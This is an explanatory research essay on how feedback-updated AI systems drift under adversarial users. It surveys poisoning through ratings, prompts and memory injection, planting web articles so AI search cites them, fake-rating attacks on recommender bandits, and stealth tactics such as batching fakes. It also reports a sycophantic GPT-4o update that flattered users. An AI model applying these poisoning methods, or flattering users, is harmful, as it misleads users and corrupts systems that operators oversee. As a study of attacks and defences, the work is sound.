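# How fast deployed AI systems drift under adversarial user populations

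## How users change a deployed AI system, and how the speed is measured

After a company releases an AI model, the numbers inside it (its weights) usually stay fixed until the company releases another. But many systems still change because of what their users do. A video site reorders its suggestions after each click, a chatbot's operator trains the next version on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on the last one, and an assistant keeps notes from past conversations. A feedback-updated system is one whose weights, scores or stored memory change through user ratings, clicks, messages or edits.

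This gives users some control over the system, and a few misuse it. An adversarial user population is a set of users, coordinated or not, whose input is meant to move a system away from what its operator intends. If they succeed, they cause drift, which is a lasting change in the system's behaviour towards all or many users that results from user input after release. Poisoning is supplying training data or feedback chosen to change what a model learns. The hostile count is the number of inputs from adversarial users, and the hostile share is the fraction of all training input that comes from them.

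How long drift takes is hard to determine from the literature because researchers measure it in inputs or training rounds, while operators and journalists use hours and days. Converting between these units requires some knowledge of how user input gets into a model.

### How a model learns from its users

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it tries. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Anything that supplies the ratings is a reward signal.

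People cannot rate every answer that a training run produces, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would have rated an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference data, which records the answers people rated up, rated down or preferred, and fit the reward model to it. Finally, they train the language model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score its answers. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data. Either way, anyone who can add to the preference data has some influence over the finished model.

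A recommender system is software that picks which films, products or posts to show each person. It estimates how much a user will like each item from what that user and similar users have clicked, bought or rated, and puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. Fake accounts that behave like ordinary customers but also praise one item can move that item up in the recommendations of real customers with similar habits.

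### The routes, from fastest to slowest

**The context channel.** User text can change a system's answers without any training, because the system reads it as a prompt, post, search result or memory. The only delay is the time the system takes to find the text. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured that delay on ten AI-search platforms, which retrieve web pages and write an answer with citations. They invented a concept that did not appear on the web, published articles about it on sites the platforms already cited often, and questioned the platforms daily. Eight of the ten cited the articles within seven days, the fastest after 24 hours and the slowest of the eight after more than five days. In a single trial, a marketing vendor published 13 posts in 28 minutes for $14, and the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them within the following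 hour.

These speeds are for subjects with no other sources to cite. When Liu and colleagues planted articles on a widely discussed matter of opinion, only three platforms picked them up. Stored copies of pages can also add a delay. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that, in tests, OpenAI's search service quoted the old version of a changed page in about 60% of follow-up questions, even though it had fetched the new version while handling the same question. Anthropic's service never did this.

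**Stored memory.** Many assistants save facts and instructions from one conversation and read them back in later ones. A planted memory takes effect the next time the assistant retrieves it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that a single hostile entry can influence an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) for a long time. Businesses already try to plant memories. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that told the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or something similar. Most of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.

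Each of those memories sits in one person's account and biases one person's answers, so I would be wrong to call it drift.

Memory that many users share removes that limit. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) showed that any user can send ordinary queries to plant records that mislead the agent when it later serves other people. Developers are meanwhile building more shared memory. *AIM* (Hasan and Vesal, 2026) presents a framework that pools knowledge across users because memory confined to one user limits what an assistant can learn. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) proposes another such design. It acknowledges that a deployed version would need defences against people who deliberately write misleading lessons, but does not test any.

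An online learner adjusts its weights after each input or small batch and often discards the input afterwards, as Korycki and Krawczyk explain in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020). A hostile input therefore affects the system almost immediately, without waiting for a release decision.

In **frequent retraining**, the operator gathers a batch of interactions, turns them into rewards, trains on them, tests the new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), deploys it, and repeats the process. The update interval is the time between one trained version reaching users and the next. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding company Cursor ships a new version as often as every five hours.

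**Occasional retraining.** Other operators collect preference data for weeks or months before they use it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every two to three months. Operators can also train on data other than ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on whatever message the user sends next, such as a correction or a complaint, and acknowledges that the method cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones. Since people write far more messages than ratings, this gives hostile users more opportunities to influence training, but also more honest input to compete against.

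### What drift is not

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its operator forbids. It affects only the session in which it is typed, so the next user gets the same system as before. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a borderline case in which hostile queries do change weights, but only those in a small add-on that the service discards when the session ends.

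Honest users also change their habits. Machine-learning researchers call a change over time in the data a system receives "concept drift", and a shop's recommender should follow its customers from winter coats to sandals. But hostile input can imitate such a shift. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors cannot distinguish the two, because they typically track a model's error rate or the statistics of incoming data, neither of which shows whether users are hostile. In a common setup, the operator responds to an alarm by replacing the old model with one trained on the most recent data, which helps hostile users if they supplied that data.

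An operator can also make a system worse even when no user acts in bad faith. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had held such behaviour in check. A faulty release like this has no drift time, because there is no first hostile input to measure from, but it is still good evidence of how long an operator takes to notice and undo a bad change.

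### The clock

Drift time is the time from the first hostile input to a stated change in behaviour. A rough estimate has two parts:

> drift time = hostile inputs needed / (number of hostile users × inputs per user per day) + wait for the next update

The fraction is the time users take to supply enough input. The wait is the time until a version trained on that input reaches the public. The wait is almost zero for online learning, and for the context channel it is the time a platform takes to find and index a page.

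*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting point for estimating how many inputs are needed. The study simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. With 200 hostile examples in a training set of 2,000, a model with 7 billion parameters became much more likely to pick false statements about invented creatures in a multiple-choice test. In a separate test with fake financial news, the effect was measurable from about 100 hostile examples, and the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share of the training set. The same model's free-text answers about the invented creatures did not change at those volumes, which is why the word "stated" in the definition matters.

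*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks. They sent an average of about 97 messages each, or roughly 1.5 a day, and together rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns. An attacker could therefore have matched the number of ratings from all 372 users by submitting about 200 hostile ones.

Suppose a change needs 200 hostile ratings and each hostile user gives 20 a day. One user would need ten days to supply them, and 100 users would need 2.4 hours. If they finish at a random point in the operator's update cycle, the average wait for the next update is half the interval, which is 2.5 hours for a five-hour interval and about 45 days for a three-month one.

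| | Update every five hours | Update every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Lone user | 10 days + 2.5 hours = about 10 days | 10 days + 45 days = 55 days |
| 100 users | 2.4 hours + 2.5 hours = about 5 hours | 2.4 hours + 45 days = about 45 days |

With the short interval, recruiting 99 helpers makes the campaign roughly fifty times faster. With the long one it saves less than a fifth of the time. Recruitment matters while gathering the inputs takes longer than the wait. Past that point the update interval dominates, and even 10,000 users could not bring the five-hour system's average much below 2.5 hours. (Users who kept to the coding assistant's ordinary pace of 1.5 inputs a day, perhaps to avoid notice, would need about 130 days alone and 1.3 days as a hundred.)

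These figures could be badly wrong for two reasons. First, hostile users who know when the operator stops collecting data can time their campaign to finish just before then, which removes most of the 45 days. Second, the formula assumes that early ratings keep their full effect. Under the five-hour interval, a lone user's 200 ratings are spread over 48 updates, about four in each. If each version trains only on fresh data, honest input may well cancel four hostile ratings before the next four arrive. Ten days would then be a lower bound, and the change might never happen. A hundred users avoid this problem because they can submit about 400 ratings within a single interval.

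### From drift to withdrawal

The change reaching users is the end of one clock and the start of two others:

> first hostile input → change reaches users → operator recognises it → operator withdraws or repairs it

Drift time covers the first arrow. Detection delay covers the second, from when the behaviour changes to when the operator recognises the change. The exposure window is the time during which people use the changed system, so it covers the second and third arrows together.

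For the faulty GPT-4o update, usable dates are available for every step after the first. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April 2025 and completed it on Friday. It recognised the problem by Sunday, a detection delay of two to three days. Late that night it softened the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version, which took around 24 hours. The exposure window was therefore four to five days.

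With that reaction time, the hypothetical campaign of 100 users under a five-hour interval would take five hours, and the public would be exposed to the result for about twenty times as long. Under a three-month interval, the exposure could last just as long, but the hostile ratings would typically sit in the operator's files for weeks first, where somebody might find them before they did any harm.

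The effects of hostile input can continue after the input is removed. In one test, Liu and colleagues deleted all their planted articles after day 11, but Doubao still cited the invented concept from day 12 through the end of the test on day 15.

A headline such as "corrupted in a day" does not separate the time a system took to change from the time since its launch or the amount of hostile input. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* says that Microsoft's chatbot Tay spent "less than a day" on Twitter, but that period starts at launch, and the article gives no date for the first hostile message. The "first 24 hours" in Microsoft's statement, quoted by DW, refers to when the company became aware of a coordinated effort. Neither figure measures how long Tay took to change. Even a correctly measured day would reveal little about how much input the change required,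 because ten people sending 20 messages each produce 200 hostile inputs, while ten thousand people doing the same produce 200,000.

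## What theory says about the number of hostile inputs needed

To estimate how quickly a system will drift, operators need to know how many hostile inputs will move it, and they rarely do. Researchers have derived this number for a few simple kinds of learner. Their results range from a few dozen inputs to cases where no finite number is enough. The difference depends mostly on whether honest users keep supplying evidence on the question the attackers are trying to influence.

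### Learners that average

The simplest learner keeps an average of its inputs. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses one such learner, a detector that guards a web server. The detector treats each incoming request as a point in space and raises an alarm if the point is further than a fixed radius from the centre, which is the mean of the requests it has learned from. Because normal traffic changes, the detector keeps learning, and each request it accepts shifts the centre slightly.

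The attacker has a malicious request that lies outside the radius. They can send requests of their own but cannot alter anyone else's, so they send acceptable ones that drag the centre towards the malicious one until the detector accepts it. Each of these requests is most effective on the straight line from the current centre to the malicious request, exactly at the edge of the accepted region. A request closer to the centre moves it less, and the detector rejects anything beyond the edge. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards the malicious request divided by the radius. At D = 1, the detector accepts a request that was originally one radius beyond the edge.

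Suppose that the detector starts with n requests, never forgets any, and then receives only hostile input. The first hostile point moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) of a radius, the next by 1/(n + 2), and so on, because each new point joins a larger average. After i hostile inputs:

> D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives i ≥ n(e^D − 1), so the number of hostile inputs an attacker needs, i, grows exponentially with the distance D. Nelson and Joseph proved this in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later derived it by a different method.

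A detector that keeps all its old points adapts poorly to legitimate change, so a practical design keeps a window of fixed size n and drops an old point whenever it adds a new one. Each hostile input then moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, regardless of how many came before, so i hostile inputs move it D = i/n radii. This holds, exactly or on average, if the detector drops its oldest point, a random point, or a notional point at the current centre. Dropping the stored point most similar to the new one preserves variety, but in simulations the displacement still grew linearly with the number of hostile inputs, and in spaces with many dimensions it grew faster than under the simpler rules. Kloft and Laskov also attacked this version using real web traffic, 20 classes of exploit and a window of 250 requests, and found that the displacement again grew linearly, at about half the rate i/n.

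Honest traffic changes the result completely. Let v be the hostile share of the updates. A hostile input pushes the centre forward by 1/n, while an honest one pulls it back by D/n on average, because honest requests still scatter around the original centre. The two forces balance when v = (1 − v)D, which is at D = v/(1 − v). The full formula is:

> expected D after i updates = (1 − c) × v/(1 − v), where c = (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i

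Here i counts every update, honest or hostile. The gap to the ceiling shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every n/(1 − v) updates, which is the system's time constant. The table compares the three cases for n = 100,000.

| Displacement sought | Hostile inputs, unlimited memory, no honest traffic | Hostile inputs, fixed window, no honest traffic | Hostile share that must be exceeded if honest traffic continues |
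|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 172,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 2 radii | 639,000 | 200,000 | 67% |
| 3 radii | 1.9 million | 300,000 | 75% |
| 5 radii | 14.7 million | 500,000 | 83% |

Kloft and Laskov simulated a window of 100,000 inputs with a hostile share of 5%. At those settings the centre can move at most 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii, so attackers can only gain acceptance for requests that started just beyond the edge. The time constant is about 105,000 updates, and the centre covers half that distance after about 73,000 updates, of which about 3,650 are hostile.

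If the detector accepts 10,000 requests an hour, the 73,000 updates needed to get halfway to the ceiling take 7.3 hours, and reaching 95% of it takes about 32. At 20 inputs a day each, 600 hostile users would make up 5% of that traffic. A site with a tenth of the traffic would need only 60 hostile users, but they would take 73 hours to get halfway. The busier site therefore drifts faster, provided it also has ten times as many hostile users. Once either site is near the ceiling, another month of hostile inputs would add almost nothing.

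The same model also gives the drift time in training rounds. If the operator retrains at intervals, using only the input since the last version, one round with a 5% hostile share moves the centre by 0.05 radii, which is 95% of the ceiling. The drift time is therefore essentially one update interval.

The window size n affects the time constant but not the ceiling, so a longer window delays the damage without limiting how large it eventually gets. It also makes the detector slower to follow honest users. After a small honest shift in traffic, a window of 100,000 closes half the gap in about 69,000 updates, close to the attackers' 73,000, and doubling the window doubles both. Under a 5% hostile share, a detector with unlimited memory has the same ceiling but needs about a million updates to reach nine-tenths of it, compared with 242,000 for the fixed window.

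The detector that never discards data is the hardest to corrupt but also the slowest to recover. Once the hostile input stops, it needs as many new honest inputs as it has already stored to lose half its displacement. The fixed-window detector needs about 69,000 honest updates to do the same.

The ceiling also depends on the detector continuing to accept honest requests. As the centre moves, the detector rejects honest requests that now fall outside the radius. Those requests stop pulling the centre back, and the hostile share of accepted requests rises, so the attack can speed up as it succeeds. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a set fraction of honest requests, the operator loads a safe earlier state and temporarily switches learning off. With a 5% hostile share, the ceiling is about 0.054 radii at a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, and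 0.080 at 2.5%. A strict limit thus preserves nearly all of the protection. However, the system cannot follow honest users while learning is off, and someone who only wanted to freeze it could try to set off the alarm deliberately.

### Learners that choose what to show

A recommender gets feedback mostly on the items it shows, so its choices determine what it can learn. Researchers model this as a multi-armed bandit. In each round, the algorithm shows one of K options and receives a reward, such as a click or a rating. It has to divide its rounds between the option that looks best and others that might turn out better.

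The ε-greedy algorithm shows the option with the best average, except in a small and shrinking fraction of rounds, when it picks at random. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) gives rarely tried options a bonus and shows the one with the highest score:

> score = average reward + 3σ × √(ln t / N)

Here t is the round number, N is the number of records the algorithm has for that option, and σ measures how much rewards vary.

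Both algorithms work well because they soon stop showing options that look bad. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker sits between the users and the algorithm and wants it to keep showing one inferior option, the target. Whenever the algorithm shows something else, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average below the target's. The algorithm then rarely tries the alternatives, so the attacker rarely has to act. Raising the target's rewards instead would require far more total change to the rewards, because a successful attacker would have to alter them in nearly every round.

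Under attack, UCB will with high probability choose each option other than the attacker's target at most 2 + 9(σ/Δ)² ln t times in t rounds, where Δ is a safety margin that the attacker chooses. With two options and Δ = σ, this limit is 64 times in the first thousand rounds, 126 in the first million and 188 in the first billion, and the attacker needs to alter no more rewards than that. If the system runs 10,000 rounds an hour, it chooses the target in more than 93% of rounds in the first six minutes.

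Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that this attacker's power is implausible, because nobody outside a restaurant app can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers. People can, however, register fake accounts and add ratings. Zeng and colleagues therefore let the attacker add records but not change them, and each fake rating has to fall within the normal scale. Their attacker is stronger in one way, since a fake account can rate any restaurant, including one the app did not recommend to it.

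Their attack relies on a result they call the suppression lemma, which shows how long UCB will ignore an option that looks bad enough. It uses a threshold ℓ somewhat below the target's average:

> ℓ = target's average − 2β − 3σδ₀, where β = √((2σ²/M) × ln(π²KM²/3δ))

M is the number of records for the target, δ is the chance of failure the attacker will tolerate, and δ₀ is a parameter the attacker chooses. If a rival's average is at or below ℓ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB will not show that rival again before round exp(N × δ₀²), where N is the number of records for the rival, including fake ones.

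The proof depends on the rival's bonus being small. Before that round, ln t is less than N × δ₀², so the bonus stays below 3σδ₀. The rival's score therefore stays below the target's average minus 2β, and the target's average is unlikely to fall that far.

To control T rounds, the attacker waits until the rival has N = ln T/δ₀² genuine records, rounded up, and then adds enough ratings at the bottom of the scale to drag its average down to ℓ:

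> fake ratings = N × (rival's average − ℓ) / (ℓ − lowest possible rating), rounded up

In an invented case that meets the paper's assumptions, two restaurants receive ratings between 0 and 1 with a narrow spread (σ = 0.05). The rival averages 0.9 and the target 0.7. The attacker wants to control a million rounds and sets δ = 0.05 and δ₀ = 1. They wait for the rival's 14th rating, by which time UCB has typically shown the target once. That makes β about 0.156 and ℓ about 0.2376. The formula gives 14 × 0.6624/0.2376, which rounds up to 40 fake ratings of zero. These lower the rival's average to 0.233, and the algorithm stops showing it. Controlling a billion rounds would take 21 genuine ratings and at most 59 fakes.

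A hundred users, each submitting 20 ratings a day, would supply the forty ratings in about half an hour. But at 10,000 rounds an hour, the rival gets its 14th rating about five seconds after launch, and every genuine rating after that raises the number of hostile ratings needed. Once the rival has 100,000 ratings, lowering its average from 0.9 to 0.7 takes about 28,600 zeros. The same hundred users would need about two weeks to submit them, and more genuine ratings would arrive in the meantime. The small numbers therefore apply to new items, sites with little traffic, and systems that have just reset their statistics.

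(The attackers could praise the target instead. After 100,000 rounds UCB would have shown it only about seven times, so 15 perfect ratings would lift its average above the rival's. But each showing brings in another genuine 0.7, and after about 16 showings the target would drop back again.)

A site's operators might notice 40 zero ratings arriving together, so Zeng and colleagues also describe an attack in limited batches. Each batch has to lower the rival's average enough to keep it hidden until the next batch. In the restaurant example, a first batch of 25 fakes lowers the average to 0.323 and keeps the rival hidden for at least another 1,300 rounds, which leaves time for the remaining 15. A batch of 20 would not guarantee any pause. The total number of fakes is of the same order either way, but a cap on ratings per hour could defeat the batched attack if it kept each batch small enough.

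The assumption about the rating scale is demanding because it requires the lowest possible rating to be well below the target's average. For clicks scored 0 or 1, with the usual σ of 0.5, the required gap is several times the width of the whole scale. Zeng and colleagues point out that a weaker condition is enough if it holds when the fakes are inserted, after the target has collected some records of its own. They tested this with ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Over a million rounds, their attack made UCB pick the least popular film 99.68% of the time. When the same number of fakes were inserted at random times, UCB picked that film 0.02% of the time, presumably because most of the fakes arrived after the popular films had built up large genuine records. The number of hostile inputs alone therefore does not determine the outcome, even in this simple system.

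The attack also works only if the algorithm stops collecting the evidence that would correct its error. A restaurant the algorithm has hidden gets no new ratings from recommended visits, but people also rate places they found for themselves. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a steady stream of such ratings could make the amount of manipulation needed grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The hostile share of the input would then decide the result, as it does for the detector.

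### Guarantees for the defender

Ordinary bandit algorithms are fragile because they make their most important decisions early. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) point out in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that an adversary can make a standard algorithm permanently discard the best option by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to ln T, where T is the total number of rounds.

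An attack's size is its total corruption C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in that round. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attack that touches 300 rounds has a C of at most 300. The damage is the system's regret, the reward it loses by not always showing the best option.

Their algorithm runs several layers in parallel. The fastest layer has no protection against corruption. Slower layers need more evidence to settle on an option, and the algorithm uses them only in a small random sample of rounds, so they receive only a small part of the corruption. When a slow layer rules out an option, the faster ones drop it too. The algorithm therefore learns quickly from clean data and more slowly from corrupted data, and the operator doesn't need to know C in advance. Regret grows in proportion to C, and Lykouris and colleagues proved that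 no algorithm can do substantially better while keeping its regret logarithmic on clean data.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) reduced the damage from corruption in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. Their algorithm works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. It estimates every option from the previous epoch alone and never discards one permanently. Total regret is the regret without corruption plus a term of order K × C, where K is the number of options and C is the total corruption. In a standard hard case with T rounds, the algorithm tolerates corruption up to about √(T/K) with almost no loss. For ten options and a million rounds, that limit is about 316, ignoring constant factors. A hundred hostile users sending 20 inputs a day each would reach it in under four hours, after which the damage would grow in proportion to their input.

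Forgetting helps the defender here, although it helped the attacker against the detector. The detector's window has a fixed size, so a constant stream of hostile input always makes up the same fraction of it. Here, hostile rewards can distort an estimate by about twice their share of the epoch. Each epoch is longer than the last, so an attacker who supplies 100 hostile rewards in every epoch loses about three-quarters of their influence each time. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends this line of work to ranked lists, which users scan from the top.

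These guarantees are compatible with the attacks that need almost no tampering because they count tampering differently. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the attacker commits to a change before learning which option the algorithm has picked, so a standing plan to spoil a rival advertisement adds to C in every round, even when the rival does not appear. A click-fraud bot sees the advertisement first and acts only when it needs to. I think this difference matters a good deal in practice, since any real user can see what the system has just shown them.

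Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, proved that an attacker who sees the algorithm's choices and can change its rewards can steer any low-regret algorithm, including those built for rewards that follow no fixed pattern. The attacker makes the target look best, and the low-regret guarantee then ensures that the algorithm mostly picks it. Low regret is also a poor measure of fairness. If two products have equal click rates, a seller who gets the system to show only theirs causes no regret.

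A defender can also test the data instead of changing the algorithm. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a test that recomputes each option's average and margin of error after every reward. If an option's rewards come from one unchanging source, the resulting intervals should all share at least one point. The test raises an alarm when they do not, and it can keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole run below a level the operator sets.

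Wang and colleagues designed the test for attackers who alter rewards, but it also works well in the restaurant example. If the operator sets the false-alarm level at 5% and genuine ratings are close to 0.9, the third of the 40 fake zeros would trigger the alarm. Stealthier attacks can still succeed against UCB and ε-greedy, depending partly on the reward from the first option the algorithm tries, because a high first reward makes it hard to make that option look worse without being detected. Wang and colleagues also constructed algorithms against which a stealthy attack almost always succeeds. A restaurant that hires a worse chef would trigger the same alarm, an example of the difficulty Korycki and Krawczyk described in distinguishing hostile input from honest change.

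### A guarantee for language models, and its limits

One guarantee applies to language models, but only when they are trained in an unusual way. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, BBoxER, which adjusts a model after its main training. It repeatedly makes a small change to the weights, compares the changed model with an earlier one, and keeps the winner. The comparison can be a vote among users. Let s be the number of preference signals per comparison (one per user or test question), b the number of comparisons, and m the number of signals an attacker can alter per comparison.

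Altered votes matter only in close contests. If an attacker controls m votes, they can reverse a result only when the honest tally lies within m votes of a tie. With s independent voters, the chance of any particular tally is at most about 0.8/√s, and there are 2m + 1 tallies close enough to a tie. Adding up the risk over b comparisons gives:

> chance that the final model changes ≤ about 0.8 × b(2m + 1)/√s

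The constant in the published theorem is half as large, apparently by mistake. It would imply a 4% chance of getting exactly 50 heads in 100 coin tosses, but the true chance is 8%. The error doesn't affect the scaling. The guarantee can fail only if m, the number of altered preferences per round, reaches roughly √s/b.

With a million voters per comparison and ten comparisons, √s/b is 100, and an attacker with ten votes in each round has at most a 17% chance of changing the final model in any way. With 100 votes, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. This does not mean that 100 votes would be enough to push the model to a particular outcome, since the theorem only covers whether the outcome stays the same.

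A hundred votes is 0.01% of the million. With 100 million voters, an attacker would need 1,000 votes, or 0.001%. More honest voters therefore raise the number of hostile votes needed but lower the share. The tolerance of Gupta and colleagues' algorithm also grows with a square root, for a related reason. Random variation in honest input grows with the square root of its volume, and hostile input does little harm while it is small compared with that variation.

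In the same paper's experiments, Labiad and colleagues used 7,473 maths problems and typically 150 comparisons, which makes √s/b about 0.6, so the guarantee does not cover even one altered preference. With 150 comparisons and a 5% risk, protection against ten altered votes per round would require about 2.5 billion voters in each comparison.

Most language models learn from gradients, which are calculations of how to adjust each weight in response to a batch of examples, rather than from comparisons of whole models. A comparison passes one bit of information from the data to the model, while a gradient for a model with 8 billion weights, at 16 bits each, has room for 128 billion bits. A few hostile records can therefore change the model without changing any majority. Labiad and colleagues state that their results do not cover GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Restricting training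 to comparisons limits what the model can learn from everyone, not just attackers. In one of their tests, ordinary fine-tuning improved maths scores about twice as much as the best BBoxER run.

It is also unsafe to assume that the detector's ceiling applies to language models. The ceiling exists because every honest input counteracts the hostile ones. In a language model, honest ratings of recipes probably do little to correct a false claim about an invented animal. This could explain why Hillel and colleagues found that the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share. If so, the relevant figure is the hostile share of inputs on the same subject, which could be close to 100% for an obscure subject even when hostile users are a tiny fraction of all users.

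Bandit theory assumes a fixed list of options, where the rewards for one give no information about the others. A chatbot composes its answers, and rating one answer can change how it responds to related questions. Hostile ratings might therefore affect more answers than the theory predicts, or honest ratings of related answers might offset them. Something like suppression could still occur, because an answer that training has made rare will receive few new ratings. An operator can counter this by asking people to judge answers the model no longer tends to give, which would serve the same purpose as the restaurant ratings from people who found the place themselves.

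Some of the assumptions favour the attackers. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows the exact position of the detector's centre at every moment, and Zeng and colleagues' formula uses the algorithm's current averages. People who rate a chatbot's answers see neither its weights nor the other ratings. They also cannot tell whether their campaign is working until the next version appears, so with updates every three months they can check four times a year.

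## Experiments with chatbots trained on user ratings

We can't reliably predict from theory how many ratings it would take to change a language model, so the estimate has to come from experiments. The published experiments use small open models, simulated users or both.

### Poisoning through prompts alone

Early research on poisoning chatbots mostly assumed an attacker who could edit the training data or who rated answers for the operator. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead considers a normal user who can only type prompts. The operator later collects some of those prompts, has the model answer them, scores the answers with a reward model and trains on the scores.

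The attack relies on the reward model mistakenly giving some toxic answers good scores. The attacker looks for prompts that tend to produce such answers by testing candidates on a small public model and a public classifier. Every hostile prompt also contains a trigger, such as a politician's name, so training makes toxic answers more likely when the trigger appears. In a stronger version, a program also searches for a string of characters to put before each prompt so that it produces the toxic answer more reliably.

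Chen and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using 4,000 training prompts. With 1% of the prompts hostile, the stronger attack produced a model whose answers had an average toxicity score of 0.078 without the name and 0.254 with it. The simpler attack produced a gap of only 26.5%. In the original model, the name slightly lowered the score.

Chen and colleagues estimated that 2 to 10 attackers could supply 1% of a set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts. They based this on the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to which the average user contributed about 38 prompts, though simple division gives two to six attackers. One person sending 20 prompts a day could supply 1% of the smallest set, or 40 prompts, in two days. These numbers may make the attack look easier than it is, because the reward models in the tests were off-the-shelf classifiers for hate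 speech, toxicity or sentiment. A reward model trained on people's judgements of whole answers would probably make different mistakes, which an outsider would have to guess.

### How a rating changes the weights

Ratings give users more direct influence because users supply the score themselves. Two common methods train on ratings without a reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses single answers, each rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected.

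Both methods compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the model it started from. For any answer, let r measure how much more likely the answer has become:

> r = ln(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer in the frozen copy)

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss:

> KTO loss for one rated answer = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

> DPO loss for one pair = −ln σ(β × (r of the preferred answer − r of the rejected answer))

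Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the copy, and the setting β controls how close the model stays to it.

KTO makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. DPO only widens the gap in likelihood between the two answers in a pair, which it can do by making the rejected answer rarer without making the preferred one common.

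### Rewarding one of two answers

An ordinary user cannot write the model's answers, and a model will rarely produce a specific false claim about a nonexistent animal unprompted. Hillel and colleagues therefore have the user ask the model to choose at random between two answers, one true and one false. The user upvotes the response if it gives the false answer and downvotes it if it gives the true one. The operator's files then contain ratings of text that the model itself produced.

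The attack works best when the two answers are about equally likely. Suppose the model picks the false answer with probability p. When it does, the user's upvote pushes the model towards that answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain has little room to become more likely. When the model picks the true answer, the downvote pushes in the same direction with a strength proportional to p. Weighting each push by how often it occurs gives:

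> average push per prompt = p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.5. At p = 0.01 or p = 0.99 it is about 0.02, so the attacker would need roughly 25 times as many prompts for the same effect.

The factor 2p(1 − p) is a better explanation for why near-equal odds help than the slightly different one Hillel and colleagues give. They point out that the gradient depends on r and that the attack picks prompts where r starts near zero. But r starts at exactly zero for every answer, since the model and its frozen copy are identical before training. With β at 0.1, as in their experiments, the S-shaped function also barely weakens the push as training goes on. Ignoring z, an answer that has become 150 times more likely still gets about 94% of the original push from that part of the formula.

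Models follow the instruction well enough for this to work. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials, and the two small models in the study, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it in 47% and 68%. By the formula above, even the 68% rate gives 87% of the maximum push.

### What the model learned

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model from 2023, and 2,000 examples, of which 200 were hostile. A public preference dataset stood in for honest users. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer after KTO training.

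| What the attacker wanted | Two-way multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about invented animals | from 5% to 51% or 65% | little or no change |
| False financial news | from 34% to 80.7% | little or no change |
| Code that skips a security check | up to 53% | 60% |

Random guessing would give a rate of 50%, so the 51% result means the attack had only reduced a model that was nearly always right about the invented animals to guessing. When the attacker added the plain question ("What is …?") to the end of the hostile prompt, the rate rose to 65%, presumably because the training examples then looked more like the test.

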